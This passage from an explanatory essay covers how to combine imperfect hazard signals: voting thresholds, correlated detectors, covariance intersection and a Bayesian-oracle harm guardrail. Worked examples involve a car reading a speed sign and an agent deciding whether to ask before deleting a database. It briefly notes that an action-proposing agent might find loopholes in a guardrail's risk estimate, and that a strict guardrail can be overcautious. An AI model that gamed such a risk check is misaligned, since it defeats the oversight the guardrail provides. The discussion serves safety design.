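so a ratio of about 10 is enough. The warning itself counts for less than before, but the silence of the other two now means very little, since each of them misses 40% of hazards anyway.

The same calculation gives the best voting rule for any ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm.

| Each signal detects | Two warnings needed | One warning enough | Caution even without a warning |
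|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of hazards | Ratio of 1 to 9,801 | 9,801 to 96 million | Above 96 million |
| 60% of hazards | 0.07 to 10 | 10 to 1,500 | Above 1,500 |

The last column shows that if a miss is bad enough and the signals are poor enough, the agent shouldn't proceed even when all of them indicate safety.

The required ratio also depends on how often signals raise false alarms. If the 60% signals did so 10% of the time, a warning would multiply the odds of a hazard by only 6, and the required ratio would rise from 10 to about 84. So a lone warning should decide when signals often miss hazards but rarely raise false alarms. It should also count for less as the number of signals grows. With ten independent 60% signals at the original false-alarm rate, nine of them silent, the ratio has to exceed about 5,700, so a one-out-of-n rule that works with three signals may work badly with ten.

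Designers are often reluctant to put a number on the ratio, particularly when a miss can kill. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the Neyman–Pearson rule, which avoids the need for one by limiting the rate of false alarms and then minimising misses. Suppose three signals each catch 60% of hazards and have a 1% false alarm rate. A limit of 3% lets the agent act on any single warning, and it misses 6.4% of hazards. If the limit is 1% and the agent can only count warnings, it has to wait for two and misses 35%. The method needs neither costs nor prior odds, but a designer who chooses the stricter limit still accepts the extra misses without stating what a miss costs.

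### When the silent signals repeat each other

If the two silent signals always give the same answer, the second adds no information. For the 60% signals, the required ratio then falls from about 10 to about 4, and the drop is far larger for accurate signals. The table assumes that the warning signal is independent of the two silent ones, and that the correlation between the silent signals is the same whether or not there is a hazard.

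| Correlation between the silent signals | Required ratio, 99% detection | Required ratio, 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,801 | 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 4,926 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 195 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 99 | 4.1 |

For the accurate signals, a correlation of just 0.01 halves the required ratio. Their silence was strong evidence against a hazard only because two good detectors would almost never miss the same one by chance, and even a few shared misses greatly weaken that evidence. The image networks and language models tested earlier had correlations far above 0.01, so a figure like 9,801 isn't credible for detectors of that kind.

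Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992), in *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems*, extended Chair and Varshney's result to correlated votes, giving an exact rule. To use it, the designer has to know the correlations within every pair, trio and larger group of signals, both with and without a hazard. That makes 8 numbers for three signals and 2,026 for ten. Nobody is likely to measure all 2,026 for rare hazards.

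Even the plain error rates may be unknown. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes estimating them during operation by counting how often each detector disagrees with the combined verdict of the others. This is risky for conservative aggregation because, if two detectors share a blind spot and the third correctly warns, the method counts the disagreement against the third and gives its next warning less weight. The method sorts the combined verdicts into reliable and unreliable ones, which should help with random errors, but detectors with the same blind spot can look very reliable.

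### Estimates with an unknown correlation

A system that combines numerical estimates can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose one car sends its estimate of a pedestrian's position to a second car, which combines it with its own estimate and sends the result back. If the first car treats that result as new evidence, it assigns too much confidence to its original measurement.

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, a method that is safe whatever the correlation. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, compare it with the formula for independent errors. If two estimates have variances P₁ and P₂, the variance P of the best combination is given by

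- independent errors: 1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂
- covariance intersection: 1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1.

Because the two weights add up to 1, evidence that both estimates share can't count twice. The agent chooses the ω that makes P smallest. For positions and other quantities with several components, the variances become matrices.

With variances of 1 and 4, the formula for independent errors gives a combined variance of 0.8. But if the errors are fully correlated, the combined estimate actually has a variance of 1.44, which is worse than the better estimate alone. Covariance intersection sets ω to 1, keeps the better estimate and reports a variance of 1. It always does this when estimating a single number, so it follows the most trusted source. Its caution is in the stated uncertainty, not in favouring the lower number, and it affects behaviour only if the agent allows for that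 uncertainty. If two sensors each put an obstacle at 40 metres with a standard deviation of 4 metres, a car that assumes the obstacle is two standard deviations closer would stop within 34.3 metres under the independent formula and within 32 metres under covariance intersection.

The method gains more when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose a radar's position error has a variance of 1 along the road and 9 across it, and a camera's has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. That is twice the variance achievable if the errors were independent, but much lower than the 9 in each sensor's weaker direction.

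Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no linear method of combining two estimates gives a tighter safe bound than covariance intersection when nothing is known about their correlation. For three estimates, their counterexample suggests that a better method may exist. The guarantee also requires each sensor to report a variance large enough to cover its actual error. A camera that misreads a taped sign but reports a low variance doesn't meet that condition, and covariance intersection may then keep the camera's reading because its reported variance is the lowest.

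### A veto for every plausible theory

An agent can also have several theories about what an action will do, without error rates for any of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows who. A majority vote fails if that person is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the right one.

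Some theory will always predict disaster, so the guardrail has to leave out implausible ones. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data so far, and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Share of the running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
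| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% |

If α is 5%, the guardrail keeps theories A, B and C, and its bound on the chance of harm is 20%. The probability-weighted average over all four theories is 3.8%. A designer who blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of harm would therefore allow this one using the average but block it using the guardrail. If α is 1%, the guardrail also keeps theory D, and the bound rises to 90%.

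Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the probability that the bound holds at every step is at least 1 − δ. This is because the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. The data points don't have to be independent.

The cautious guardrail can block too many actions when α has to be very small. If the true theory starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 1 in 20,000, and almost any theory that the data haven't ruled out can then block an action. In a simulated game, an agent chose among ten options, and the game exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions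 were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the average chance of harm, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The comparison probably favors the guardrail based on the average, because the agent's prior matched how the game was set up, and designers can't assume such a match for real agents.

The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, all the theories can underestimate the harm at once, as signals with a common blind spot do. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to keep the agent that proposes actions from finding loopholes in the risk estimate, and how to limit overcaution. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

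Using a guardrail in cars and software agents raises two practical problems. Risks accumulate, so a guardrail that allows actions with a 10% chance of harm allows a 93% chance of harm over 25 of them. Rejecting an action must also be safe. The game ended when the guardrail rejected all ten options, but a car travelling at 108 km/h is still moving if both braking and carrying on look too risky.

### Slowing, looking again or asking

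On the ordinary road, where the camera misread the sign as 110, driving at 78 km/h easily passes the expected-cost test. Traffic is already moving at that speed, so the car would lose almost no time even if the camera is usually right. On an empty road, it would lose about two minutes over 10 kilometres, which is still minor compared with the risk of driving 30 km/h too fast.

The motorway case is harder. With the figures assumed earlier, traffic flowing at 108 lowered the chance that the 30 sign applied to about 2%, or odds of 1 to 50. If the car could only keep its speed or brake to 30, it should brake only if ignoring a valid sign were over 50 times as bad as driving at 30 needlessly. That seems unlikely, since both mistakes can kill. But the car can also slow to 90 and look for another sign. The table compares the three responses using invented costs.

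| Response | Cost if 30 applies | Cost if it doesn't | Expected cost at 2% | Highest expected cost, 0.5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 108 | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Ease off to 90 and look again | 40 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Brake to 30 | 0 | 30 | 29.4 | 29.9 |

Pure maximin picks braking to 30 because its worst-case cost is 30, compared with 40 or 100 for the other options. It would still do so even if the chance that the sign applied were one in a million. Expected cost narrowly favours easing off. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also favours easing off, by a larger margin, if the designer knows only that the chance that the sign applies is between 0.5% and 10%.

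Adding a middle option lets the car react to much weaker warnings while braking hard less often. The car should then start easing off at a 1.6% chance and brake to 30 only above 42%, instead of braking to 30 once the chance passes 23%.

For the database agent, suppose again that one requested deletion in 1,000 would hit a live database, that a question takes two minutes and that a mistake costs 100 hours. A miss then costs 3,000 times as much as a needless question, so the agent should ask if the odds exceed 1 to 3,000. The effect of each signal depends on these assumed rates:

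| Signal | Live databases | Staging copies | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file lists it as production | 95% | 2% | × 47.5 |
| Host name contains "staging" | 5% | 90% | ÷ 18 |
| User calls it old test data | 5% | 80% | ÷ 16 |

If the three signals were independent, the odds would be about 1 to 6,100, and the agent would delete the database without asking. But the host name may be the user's only reason for believing that the data are test data. In that case, the user's description adds no evidence beyond the host name, the odds are about 1 to 380, and the agent should ask.

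The agent can also run another check before it asks the user. Suppose a ten-second check shows connections in the past day for 99% of live databases and 20% of staging copies. If it shows none, the odds that the database is live drop to about 1 to 30,000, and the agent can go ahead. Otherwise it asks. Counting the expected loss from the rare live database that the check misses, this averages about 44 seconds per deletion, compared with two minutes for asking every time, assuming that users catch every mistake they are asked about.
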